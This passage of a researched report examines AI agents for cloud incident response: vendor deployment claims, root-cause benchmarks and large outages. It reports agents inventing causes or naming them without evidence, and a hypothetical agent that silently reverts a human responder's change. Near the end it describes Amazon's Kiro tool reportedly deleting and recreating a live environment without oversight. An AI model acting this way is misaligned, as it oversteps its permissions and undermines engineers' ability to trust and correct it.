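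When AWS's agent sorts tickets, it links any it judges to be duplicates to the main investigation instead of investigating them separately. This saves work, but if the agent is wrong, a different fault could go unexamined.

ResolveAI's agent, Primary On-call, does the most without approval. It takes the page in the engineer's place and investigates, then closes the alert, mitigates the problem if the team's policy permits, or escalates to an engineer with its findings. After a mitigation, it monitors the system until the recovery is stable. ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’* reports that PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, presents its new agent, Paige, as a "digital assistant" to the people responding.

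ResolveAI leaves the timeouts in the customer's existing paging system as an independent backstop, so a page still reaches someone if the agent fails to answer it. The timeouts would not help if the agent promptly closed a real alert as harmless. An engineer might then discover the mistake only from a later alert, a customer, or the investigation records that ResolveAI keeps for review.

The company says its agent handles "up to 80%" of paged alerts without escalating. Salesforce's CRM Analytics team reports more than 70%, but from a test done before the team added the agent to its paging path. If engineers still received those pages, as they do in the trial period ResolveAI describes, the 70% refers to alerts the agent would have closed.

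### Microsoft's changing counts

Microsoft has published the largest deployment figures, but they are hard to reconcile, especially those for hours saved. In November 2025, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) reported that the agent had saved Microsoft's product teams a total of over 20,000 engineering hours so far. In March 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reported over 20,000 hours "every month". Less than four weeks later, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported more than 50,000 hours over nine months.

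That is about 5,600 hours a month, while the March rate would have produced 180,000 hours in nine months. The November and April figures are compatible if savings accumulated steadily, so somebody probably mistook an old total for a monthly rate. Estimating the hours saved requires guessing how long people would have taken without the agent, and none of the posts explains how Microsoft does this.

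Jain and AbdulAziz also describe the incident count differently. Jain reported more than 1,300 agents and more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated", or about 27 incidents per agent. AbdulAziz gave the same number of incidents but described them as "handled autonomously". An agent that restarts a server after an engineer approves may have mitigated the incident, but it hasn't handled it autonomously. AbdulAziz also writes that people remain involved for approval "when required", so it is unclear in how many of the 35,000 incidents a person approved the agent's actions.

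Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), published on 25 August, reports that the agent was in use in more than 3,000 internal services and "processing" more than 1.5 million incidents, with up to 50% resolved without human intervention. The incident total is 43 times the April count, less than five months later. If half of the 1.5 million were resolved without human intervention, those 750,000 incidents would still be 21 times the number the agent had supposedly handled autonomously by April.

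Wider use must explain some of this, but "processed" probably also includes incidents that the agent only read or sorted. "Up to" could mean that half is the overall share or the best result from a single service. The other two figures don't show how fast use grew, because the March figure is 1,300 agents and the August figure is 3,000 services, and one agent may cover several services.

Some incidents in these counts may also be minor. One engineer whom AbdulAziz quotes praises the agent first for handling quota requests, which staff used to process by hand. If Microsoft counts those requests as incidents, its total includes routine administrative work. Repetition can also inflate a total. An agent that restarts the same leaking server every night for a year could add 365 mitigated incidents, nearly all of which an engineer could have prevented by fixing the leak in the first week.

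According to vyomnagrani, the dashboard in Microsoft's product sorts incidents into those the agent reviewed, those it assisted with, those it mitigated and those still waiting for a person. This is a more useful breakdown than Microsoft's announcements give. Published totals for each category, split by severity and by whether the team had seen the fault before, would show what kind of work the agents have taken over. Malesevic and Heiser report that Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how many needed approval. None of these companies states how many incidents its engineers still investigate themselves from the first alert, so their figures cannot show how much practice those engineers are getting.

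## How often do the agents find the right cause, and do they shorten outages?

The deployment figures don't measure how often an agent's diagnosis is right. Measuring that requires knowing the true cause. Some researchers inject faults, meaning they break a test system on purpose and ask the agent what is wrong. They then know the cause for certain and can test every agent on the same fault. But injected faults are usually single, sudden and of a known type, while real outages may develop slowly from several weaknesses.

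Other researchers use reports of past incidents and treat the cause that engineers recorded as the correct answer. These incidents are real, but a report may omit a contributing cause, and it was written with hindsight. Companies can also have people grade an agent's diagnoses of live incidents. This is the closest to real incident response, but incidents differ between teams, and a grader who has already read the agent's answer may find it more convincing than it deserves.

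Google grades the records it tests its agents on as bronze, silver or gold, with the expert-verified Gold data at the top.

### Injected faults

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. They ran each fault on a live cluster, confirmed that it produced symptoms, and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. The agents then investigated the recordings, each choosing its own queries from the same available evidence. Recordings make it easier to compare agents fairly, because on a live test system the same fault can be milder or more severe each time.

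An answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault, and joint accuracy is the share of correct answers. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several Qwen models, worked in the same simple loop. GLM-5.1 did best on the shop, with a joint accuracy of 0.78, and GPT-5 did best on the ticket system, with 0.68. The eleven models averaged 0.59 on the shop and 0.49 on the ticket system.

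The software around the model also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues reran GLM-5.1 with a larger query budget in both the simple loop and Codex, a program built for coding agents. Joint accuracy rose from 0.81 in the loop to 0.86 in Codex on the shop, and from 0.55 to 0.67 on the ticket system. Each score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a commercial agent that uses the same model may do better or worse.

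Accuracy falls steeply on the harder faults, which these averages don't show. Wang and colleagues labelled each fault category easy, medium or hard before the test, according to how directly the symptoms point to the cause. The table gives the joint accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Shop: easy | Shop: medium | Shop: hard | Tickets: easy | Tickets: medium | Tickets: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
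| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

On the ticket system, GPT-5 diagnosed nearly nine in ten of the easy and medium faults and none of the hard ones. Easy faults often produce an event that identifies the problem, such as a failed download of a program's image. The hard faults on this system were performance problems, such as network delay or an overloaded processor, in which every service can look healthy while slowness spreads from one to the next.

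In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same ticket system to test agents on an easier task, finding the service where a fault started. They tested ten combinations of agent design and model on 500 injected faults, which gave 5,000 complete investigations. With Qwen3.5-Plus, nine agent designs found the right service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases. They tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only one of those designs, where it found the right service in 90.0% of cases, compared with 79.2% for Qwen.

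The three designs that performed best with Qwen were general research or coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The five designs built specifically for root cause analysis scored between 42.6% and 53.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the general agents' ability to keep querying as evidence emerged, while most of the specialised ones followed a fixed procedure or had limited access to data. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the specialised designs, since some of their components were unavailable or did not work with the chosen models.

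Faults further from the service raising the alarm were also harder to find with Qwen, but not with Sonnet 4.6, a better model. With Qwen, Claude Code found 89.5% of faults two steps away but only 57.1% of those five steps away. Sonnet 4.6 scored between 85.7% and 96.8% at every distance.

### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having confirmed it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on both the shop and the ticket system. These included unconfirmed answers in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket cases, or nearly half of its correct answers on the shop and more than two fifths on the ticket system.

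To measure this, annotators listed the facts needed to establish each cause, allowing for different routes to the same fact. To check whether these lists were too strict, Wang and colleagues read 100 of the incomplete investigations by three models. In 73% of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22%, it guessed between explanations without enough evidence to tell them apart. Only 5% reached the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed.

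In one shop case, responses from the product catalogue slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent answered that the code contained an artificial delay. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened it. The agent was working from a list of permitted answers that included "artificial delay". An engineer in a real outage has no such list, and a slow database could cause the same slowdown.

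Lu and colleagues also tested understanding by asking each agent to map how the fault had spread from service to service. They scored the links on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true map. Even when an agent had found the fault's source, no set-up averaged more than 0.67. Sonnet 4.6 found the source far more often than Qwen, but when both were right, its maps were only slightly more accurate, scoring 0.67 against 0.66.

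Other benchmarks show a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues report results from OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 injected faults with the causal steps marked. The agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases, but traced a verified path to it in 61.5% and found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. The last figure matters most for large incidents, where a fix based on one contributing cause may leave the others in place.

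Zhao and colleagues also describe ORCA-bench, which gives coding agents 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system. The agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. Access to the source code changed every measure of their performance, so an agent's score depends partly on what it is allowed to read. All the tasks run on one test system, so the 40% figure may not apply elsewhere.

### Real incidents on paper

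Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) used real incidents instead in *CloudIR-Bench*. They collected 950 published reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that revealed the cause. They gave eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, only the title and a short summary of each incident. The models had no telemetry or tools, so the benchmark tests what a model can infer from a first description of an outage.

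They graded 375 of the proposed causes by hand, one for each of 125 incidents from GPT-4.1 and from two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models were right 99 times (26.4%), but only seven of those answers matched the recorded cause precisely, and nearly all the others left out details. An engineer given only the summary might not do much better, and the benchmark includes no engineers for comparison. But an engineer could say that the summary was not enough. The models declined to give a cause only 16 times, although the task asked for one.

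Earlier work often scored an answer by how closely its wording or meaning resembled the recorded cause, but the study's results show that a high score is poor evidence that an agent found the cause. On BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning, every model's top answers averaged between about 77 and 82 out of 100. One of the incidents occurred in July 2022, when a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers, prevented Google's customers from attaching files to support requests. One model's answer gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database". It scored well because it repeated the symptom in words similar to those of the recorded cause.

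The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these three studies are GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared in September 2026. Sonnet's results on distant faults suggest that the older scores understate what current agents can do. It is unclear how much they understate it on the hard performance faults, because GPT-5 scored zero on those in the ticket system despite doing very well on the easier faults there.

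### A broken cache that looked like a shortage

At the QCon London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, described a live failure that Claude misdiagnosed. A cache had broken, but Claude repeatedly blamed a lack of capacity. A cache stores results so that servers do not have to produce them again. When it breaks, the same requests create more work and can overload the servers, which makes the problem look like a lack of capacity. Adding servers might help users for a while, but an engineer who accepts the diagnosis may stop looking for the broken cache.

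Agents make similar mistakes in tests. Lu and colleagues reviewed all 154 failed investigations by the one agent design they had run with both models, Sonnet and Qwen. In 42% of Sonnet's failures and 33% of Qwen's, the agent followed the most prominent signal without checking whether it was a cause or a consequence. In 28% and 35%, respectively, it kept an early hypothesis after finding evidence against it. The two mistakes often occurred in the same investigation.

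The two models also failed in different ways. Qwen tended not to collect the decisive evidence. In half of its failures, for example, it never compared the system with its healthy state before the incident. Sonnet usually had the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its failures, it misinterpreted which side of a call between two services the telemetry described, which can lead it to blame the service that was affected instead of the one that caused the problem. A stronger model's wrong answers may therefore rest on more evidence, which would make them harder to dismiss.

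An agent can create misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection using the wrong port number. The connection failed because of the wrong port, but an agent could then mistake that failure for a symptom of the incident.

Better telemetry would prevent some of these errors but probably not all of them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of six open-source models separately from data collection. The models received the relevant alerts, already extracted from the telemetry, and tools for exploring a map of how the system's parts depend on each other, so they did not have to search raw logs or write code. Across 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, they still showed 16 common types of reasoning failure. Another language model labelled the failures and people checked its labels, so the study is better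 evidence that such failures occur than of exactly how often.

Simple measures can reduce some of these errors. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that shows an agent what data exist before its first query and makes it check its evidence before it answers. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Agents became much less likely to abandon a source of evidence after one failed query. But they confused the two sides of a call about as often as before, so it seems easier to make an agent search more widely than to make it understand what it finds.

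The same experiments show that a single diagnosis depends partly on luck. On a set of 400 incidents, one agent without DiagGuard averaged 43.5% accuracy over five rounds, but it found the right cause at least once for 62.3% of the incidents. An engineer who sees only one attempt cannot tell whether a second would have given a different answer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a more favourable case, a live incident that Claude reportedly solved in about two hours. A single success does not show how long engineers would have taken, and Anthropic had an interest in reporting it, since the piece is about how much of the company's development work Claude now does. Palcuie's example is also a single case, but it deserves a little more trust because it is unflattering to his employer. Together, the two cases show that Anthropic's models can solve one live incident and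 get stuck on another, but not how often either happens.

### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

AWS claimed 94% root cause accuracy for its DevOps Agent during the preview, and up to 75% shorter resolution times. One customer reported 84% accuracy. ResolveAI reports that its agent improved from 6.9% to 38.8% on hard cases. Research results also vary widely. According to Zhao and colleagues, the best agent in a 2025 paper solved 11.34% of the 335 failures in the original OpenRCA benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% in the study by Lu and colleagues.

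Much of this spread comes from differences in what counts as a correct answer. Lu and colleagues accept the name of the right service. Wang and colleagues also require the type of fault, chosen from a list they supply, while Tran and colleagues require the model to state the cause in its own words. A person grading a live incident might accept any lead that turned out to be useful. The definition can change the score considerably even within one benchmark. On the shop, GPT-5 picked the right component in 86% of cases, and both the component and the fault in 68%.

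The choice of incidents matters at least as much. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can appear more accurate if it attempts only easy incidents or passes the hard ones to people. They want every accuracy figure reported with the number of incidents the agent could have attempted and the number it did attempt.

An agent can have high overall accuracy and still misdiagnose most incidents with new causes. On the Microsoft email service where Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot, a quarter of the incidents had a new category of cause. An agent that diagnosed every repeat correctly and every new incident wrongly would score 75% there. With the same mix, an agent with 84% accuracy could have solved as few as 36% of the new incidents, while one with 94% accuracy must have solved at least 76% of them. But if only one incident in 20 had a new cause, an agent could reach 94% and get every new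 one wrong. Without knowing the mix, a reader cannot tell how well the agent AWS describes diagnoses new causes.

ResolveAI's figures at least concern hard cases. If the company used the same cases both times, the figures are decent evidence that its agent improved quickly. At 38.8%, the agent still fails on about six in ten hard cases, which shows how far results on such cases can fall below a headline average.

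### Time saved

A correct diagnosis does not necessarily end the harm to users sooner, because engineers often mitigate an incident before they know its cause. AWS's figure of "up to 75%" is a best result for time to resolve, so we can infer little from it about how much sooner users typically get their service back.

Google reports a smaller but better-supported improvement, a 10% cut in time to mitigate, measured in an A/B test. Such a test compares work done with a tool against similar work done without it over the same period. This rules out most of the other explanations for an improvement after a company adopts an agent, such as a quieter season, a new team or better alerts. The effect is modest, however. Engineers mitigated Chan and Cooper's example incident in less than 20 minutes, so a 10% cut would have saved them about two minutes.

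Google also gives a figure of 44% for its Investigation Dashboards, which gather the results of automatic symptom checks. This figure deserves the same confidence only if the comparison was equally careful. If engineers chose when to open a dashboard, they probably used it most for incidents that its checks already covered, and those incidents might have gone faster anyway. The figure would then reflect the choice of incidents as well as the effect of the tool.

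Controlled comparisons of this kind are rare. Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system from E0, an untested proposal, to E4, a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, none had E4 evidence and 12 had E3, which shows that people use a system but not that outages got shorter. The only E4 result they found in the wider literature was for Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Google's A/B test comes closer to E4 than the other company figures here.

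Agents can also save time on average but lengthen the outages they misdiagnose. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, most agents that worked step by step took longer on the cases they failed. Claude Code with Qwen used about 51 rounds of queries when it found the right service and 63 when it did not. The extra rounds did not improve understanding of how the fault had spread. An engineer who waits for the agent to finish before investigating will tend to wait longest for the least useful diagnoses.

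### Do failures concentrate in unfamiliar incidents?

They probably do, but none of these studies measures it directly. The benchmarks sort incidents by how hard they are to diagnose, and a hard incident isn't necessarily new. For example, network delay is among the most familiar problems in the field, yet GPT-5 failed to diagnose it every time on the ticket system.

The benchmarks also leave out most of what makes an outage novel. Wang and colleagues took fault types from official documentation, developers' forums and research papers. They generated 800 candidate faults and dropped 46 that did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. Each remaining fault had a known name, and the agent received that name among its options. Real outages can involve a cause that nobody has listed, or symptoms that come and go.

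One of their experiments does bear on familiarity, and it found that knowing a precedent did not reliably help. They gave three models records of successful past investigations, drawn from a pool that covered the same causes as the test. Average joint accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the shop but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on the larger ticket system. Runbook-style guidance distilled from the same records made little difference on either, with averages of 0.71 and 0.60.

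Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent doesn't yet know the cause and has to search for precedents by symptom, and faults with different causes can have similar symptoms. The past case it retrieves may then omit the check that the present one needs. This could make some novel outages harder for an agent with a long memory, since an outage that resembles a common incident would bring up many misleading precedents. The broken cache posed this danger because it looked like a shortage of capacity, which is a common problem with a standard remedy.

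Zhao and colleagues propose a test that would come closer to answering the question. It would include incidents whose true cause is missing from the agent's list of candidates, and others where the evidence fits several causes equally well. The agent would earn credit for saying what evidence was missing, choosing a safe next check or calling a person. A company could run a version of this test on its own records. It would withhold every past case and runbook for one class of failure, then compare the agent's diagnoses of that class with and without that material.

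## What have engineers needed to know in outages nobody had seen before?

Cloud companies' reports on their largest outages show some of what the benchmarks miss about novel outages, those that no runbook, past incident or prepared fix covers. The reports are imperfect evidence because companies write them for customers after the event. They describe what engineers did but seldom what they knew or where they learned it, so readers must infer much of that knowledge from the engineers' actions.

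### An empty record at AWS

A disruption to services in us-east-1, AWS's group of data centres in Northern Virginia, lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns a name into network addresses. DynamoDB has so many DNS records that AWS relies on software to keep them current.

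A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was by then out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region and left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair.

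Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage by 12:38 am, 50 minutes after it began. To do this, they had to know that the failing services all depended on DynamoDB, dependencies that AWS presumably had on record. They also had to recognise that the automation would not recover without help, although AWS had designed it to recover from a wide range of problems. They didn't yet need to understand the timing fault, which no document could have described because nobody knew it existed.

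By 1:15 am, the engineers had used temporary fixes to reconnect some internal services and repair internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They therefore had to know which of their tools depended on the failed database. They restored all the DNS records by 2:25 am, and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes.

### A recovery that stalled

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when the database did. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages the physical machines that host those servers. DWFM holds a lease on each machine and confirms the lease every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. During the DNS failure, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 will not start a new one on a machine without a lease.

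When DynamoDB came back, DWFM tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, so DWFM made no progress. AWS writes that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure" and that engineers took care not to cause further problems. After trying several mitigations, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM servers at 4:14 am, nearly two hours after the database had recovered. This emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every machine had a lease.

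Restarting a program is one of the most ordinary fixes, and any runbook might suggest it. But the engineers here needed knowledge of the system to work out that the queue itself had become the fault, that they could safely empty it, and that it would fill up again unless they held back new requests.

The recovery then caused new failures. EC2 could start servers again, but they came up without a working connection because Network Manager, the program that sends each server its network settings, had hours of delayed updates to process. A separate system, which checks the health of AWS's load balancers and the servers behind them, tested the new servers too early and counted them as failed. It took healthy capacity out of service, returned it when the next check passed, then removed it again. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity.

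At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, which resolved the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 pm, after EC2 had recovered. Switching it off was right because the checks were failing because network settings arrived late, not because servers were broken. Disabling a safeguard during an outage would normally be reckless. An agent like Google's, which works from an approved list of tools, could have done the same only if someone had foreseen the need and put that action on the list.

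AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, and it is building tests of DWFM's recovery. If the same stall happens again, engineers should have some information to work from.

### Cloudflare's intermittent errors

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its outage of 18 November 2025 began with a routine change to database permissions. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query rebuilds the file of "features", the traits that the model uses, every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes the file to every machine in its network.

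After the permissions change at 11:05 UTC, the query also returned duplicate entries from a second set of tables, which more than doubled the number of rows. The program that routes customers' traffic had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so that Cloudflare normally used. The new file exceeded the limit and the program crashed. Whoever wrote the query had assumed it would return results from only one database, but nothing in the query enforced this.

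Customers were seeing errors by 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and the team had an incident call running four minutes later. But the symptoms were misleading. The network kept failing and recovering, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's own systems, also went down, in what turned out to be a coincidence. Very large distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, had been frequent recently, and the team suspected another one.

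Workers KV, a storage service, was performing poorly because its requests passed through the program that was crashing. Its poor performance seemed to be causing failures elsewhere, so engineers also spent time trying to bring it back to normal by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts.

To explain the intermittent errors, engineers needed to know that the file was rebuilt every five minutes and that only part of the database cluster had received the permissions change. Whenever the query ran on an updated part, the whole network got a bad file, and it recovered once the query ran on a part that had not been updated. The people who maintained the bot product would have known the schedule, and those who ran the database would have known about the gradual rollout. Cloudflare does not say who connected the two facts, or when the team stopped suspecting an attack.

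At 13:05, before the team had settled on the cause, it reduced the damage by moving Workers KV and Cloudflare's login product, Access, to an older version of the routing program. The older version had the same problem with the file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They worked on several repairs in parallel, and restoring an earlier version of the file was the quickest. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, tested an old one, and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30.

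The diagnosis took about two hours and the repair less than one. Going back to the last good version is a standard mitigation that can work even when the cause is new. An agent that listed recent changes might well have shortened the search, because the permissions change came less than half an hour before the first errors. It would still have had to connect that database change to a crash several steps away, when more obvious clues suggested an attack. Agents in the benchmark tests often failed by following the most prominent signal.

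Neither AWS nor Cloudflare mentions an AI agent in its account of the response.

### Microsoft's day without email

In November 2026, when incident agents were in much wider use, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, could not reach their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) ranks the outage among the year's largest. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle Exchange Online's traffic. Three conditions together exposed the defect: capacity reduced by maintenance, Teams chat traffic that had moved onto the same gateways, and peak North American use. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have done no harm without the defect.

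As servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

Microsoft's engineers also had to revise an early explanation. It took them until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a spike in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Either could overload the remaining servers, but a traffic spike would pass or could be handled by adding capacity, whereas here engineers had to find out why servers were failing.

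The prepared fixes then proved inadequate. The defect came in an update that had begun rolling out in July, so the usual tools for undoing a recent change could not quickly reverse it. iTnews adds that Microsoft's automated recovery was not built for such a broad failure. When a server came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again, much as the queue had overwhelmed DWFM at AWS. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged during the outage that some of its recovery changes had not worked as expected.

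Engineers eventually wrote a new update that returned the code to its earlier state. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and put it back. They did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time, so someone had to judge how much capacity to remove from a service that was already short of it.

It isn't clear whether an agent took part in the response. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft described the outage as "not related to cyber or AI", but that statement concerns the cause. iTnews credits engineers with building and applying the update and mentions no agent. Thousands of Microsoft's internal services use Azure SRE Agent, so it may have gathered evidence for some of the teams involved, but that is a guess.

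### The abilities these outages called for

| Ability | Where engineers needed it |
|---|---|
| Giving up a wrong explanation | Cloudflare's team first suspected an attack, and Microsoft's a spike in traffic |
| Predicting what an action will do to other parts of the system | AWS's engineers had to limit new work as well as restart DWFM |
| Choosing what to sacrifice | AWS delayed background jobs in Lambda, its service for running customers' code, to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer |
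| Overriding automation that is doing harm | AWS switched off the load balancers' automatic failover |
| Making a fix that does not yet exist | Microsoft's engineers wrote an update because their rollback tools could not help |
| Combining what different teams know | Cloudflare's intermittent errors made sense only to someone who knew about both the file and the database |
| Working without the usual tools | AWS had to repair its own internal tools partway through the recovery |

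General skill helps somewhat with the first of these, but most of the others depend on knowing the particular system. The AWS recovery is the clearest example because each step changed the load on the next part. Engineers had to restore the database first, then the leases, then the network settings, and they lifted the limits on new requests last.

These are unusually large outages, and smaller novel ones may require less of engineers. The reports also don't show that an agent could not have done what the engineers did. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, the Anthropic engineer who described Claude's mistake about the broken cache, also described a case where Claude did better. On 31 December, with few staff at work, errors began to rise on the Claude Opus 4.5 model. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it found a bug in the image-processing code, triggered when a request contained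 exactly 22 images. It then looked at who was sending such requests.

About 200 accounts were involved, and all had started that evening. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same pattern of email address, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud and advised Palcuie to stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team that owned the code and would not have called the account-abuse team. Claude revised the explanation and combined evidence from two teams' areas, and did both better than an experienced engineer thought he would have done himself.

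But Claude relied on information from someone who knew the system. Palcuie had written it a description of how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and another file listed where to find the company's most important data. In the case of the broken cache, he had corrected Claude six or seven times. He could store that correction, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations that nobody has written down. Palcuie thinks engineers make this mistake too, but that experience of past outages makes them less likely to make it.

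### Who keeps everyone informed?

A large outage brings in people who have never worked together and who each know one part of the system. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), on the blog Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that vendors have built agents to diagnose and mitigate outages but have neglected coordinating the responders. In his example, the team that owns an overloaded database can see that the pattern of queries has changed, but only the team that sends the queries can explain why.

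Hochstein's other reason for having several responders is fixation, in which a responder settles on one theory and keeps pursuing it without results. A colleague who asks how they know it isn't something else may be enough to end the fixation. He expects future agents to fixate less but never to stop entirely, since very intelligent people still do it. A single agent may be enough for many incidents, but a company has to recover from all of them, so it will eventually need several responders, whether people, agents or both.

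This is a reason to coordinate, but not by itself a reason to keep people involved. Several agents could investigate different theories in parallel, as Google's AI Operator already does. But agents built on similar models can share a false assumption, while a person from another team at least brings different experience.

Responders also need what Hochstein calls common ground, an up-to-date shared picture of the harm to customers, the current theories, who is testing them and what anyone has changed. An incident manager maintains this picture. Agents already help by summarising an incident for someone who has just joined, but the newcomer has to ask for the summary, and it is soon out of date. A good incident manager notices when two people are testing the same idea, or when someone is about to act on old information, and steps in without being asked. Hochstein argues that to do this, an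 agent would need a model of what each responder currently believes.

One reader replied to the post with a plausible example in which an agent changes a setting without telling anyone, another responder reverses the unexplained change, and the agent changes it back. Such conflicts could easily have happened during the AWS recovery, because teams were limiting traffic, restarting servers and switching off safeguards in services that depended on each other.

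Writing in February 2026, Hochstein acknowledged that he might have missed some products. Another reader replied that his own company was building an agent for this purpose. Microsoft has since let its agent join team chats and work with other teams' agents, which gives it more of the information a coordinator needs. But an agent that shares its findings still needs further development before it can tell who needs them.

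### When the agent goes down too

An incident agent depends on a language model, the cloud that runs it, and the tools and permissions it uses to reach the failing system. An outage that affects any of these may leave the company without the agent when it most needs help. Anthropic faces this problem because its engineers use Claude to investigate failures of Claude. According to Palcuie's QCon London profile, he has to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down".

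The agent may be available during smaller failures but not during the worst ones. On New Year's Eve, Claude could still investigate the errors on Opus 4.5 because most of the service was working.

Permissions are an easier dependency to overlook. During the AWS outage, the service that issues temporary credentials in us-east-1 returned errors until 1:19 am. An agent that needed new credentials from it could have been locked out for the first hour and a half, even if its model was working. Any agent that relied on the internal tools AWS repaired by 1:15 am would have had the same problem. Engineers can lose access too, and some AWS customers could not sign in to the company's console that night. But a person can call a colleague who still has access, or may remember how the system works without looking it up.

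A company can reduce the risk by running its agent in a different region or keeping a second model in reserve. A second model would not help if both models needed the same broken tool. During Microsoft's outage, the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants read Microsoft 365 data both produced errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A team that kept its runbooks or incident notes in Microsoft 365 could have switched from one company's model to the other's and still been unable to read them.

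Backups can also fail to start. On the night of the outage, AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass the system that holds account information if that system failed to answer. The system gave invalid answers instead, so the bypass did not start, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 am. An agent that receives incomplete telemetry could fail in a similar way, by continuing to produce diagnoses that look normal. Engineers would first have to notice that they could no longer rely on it.

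### The Kiro dispute

In December 2025 an AWS service failed after an engineer used Amazon's Kiro coding tool, and the two published accounts disagree about why. The Financial Times, citing four people, reported a 13-hour interruption. According to PC Gamer's summary of that report, engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this was one of at least two recent outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue by itself, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

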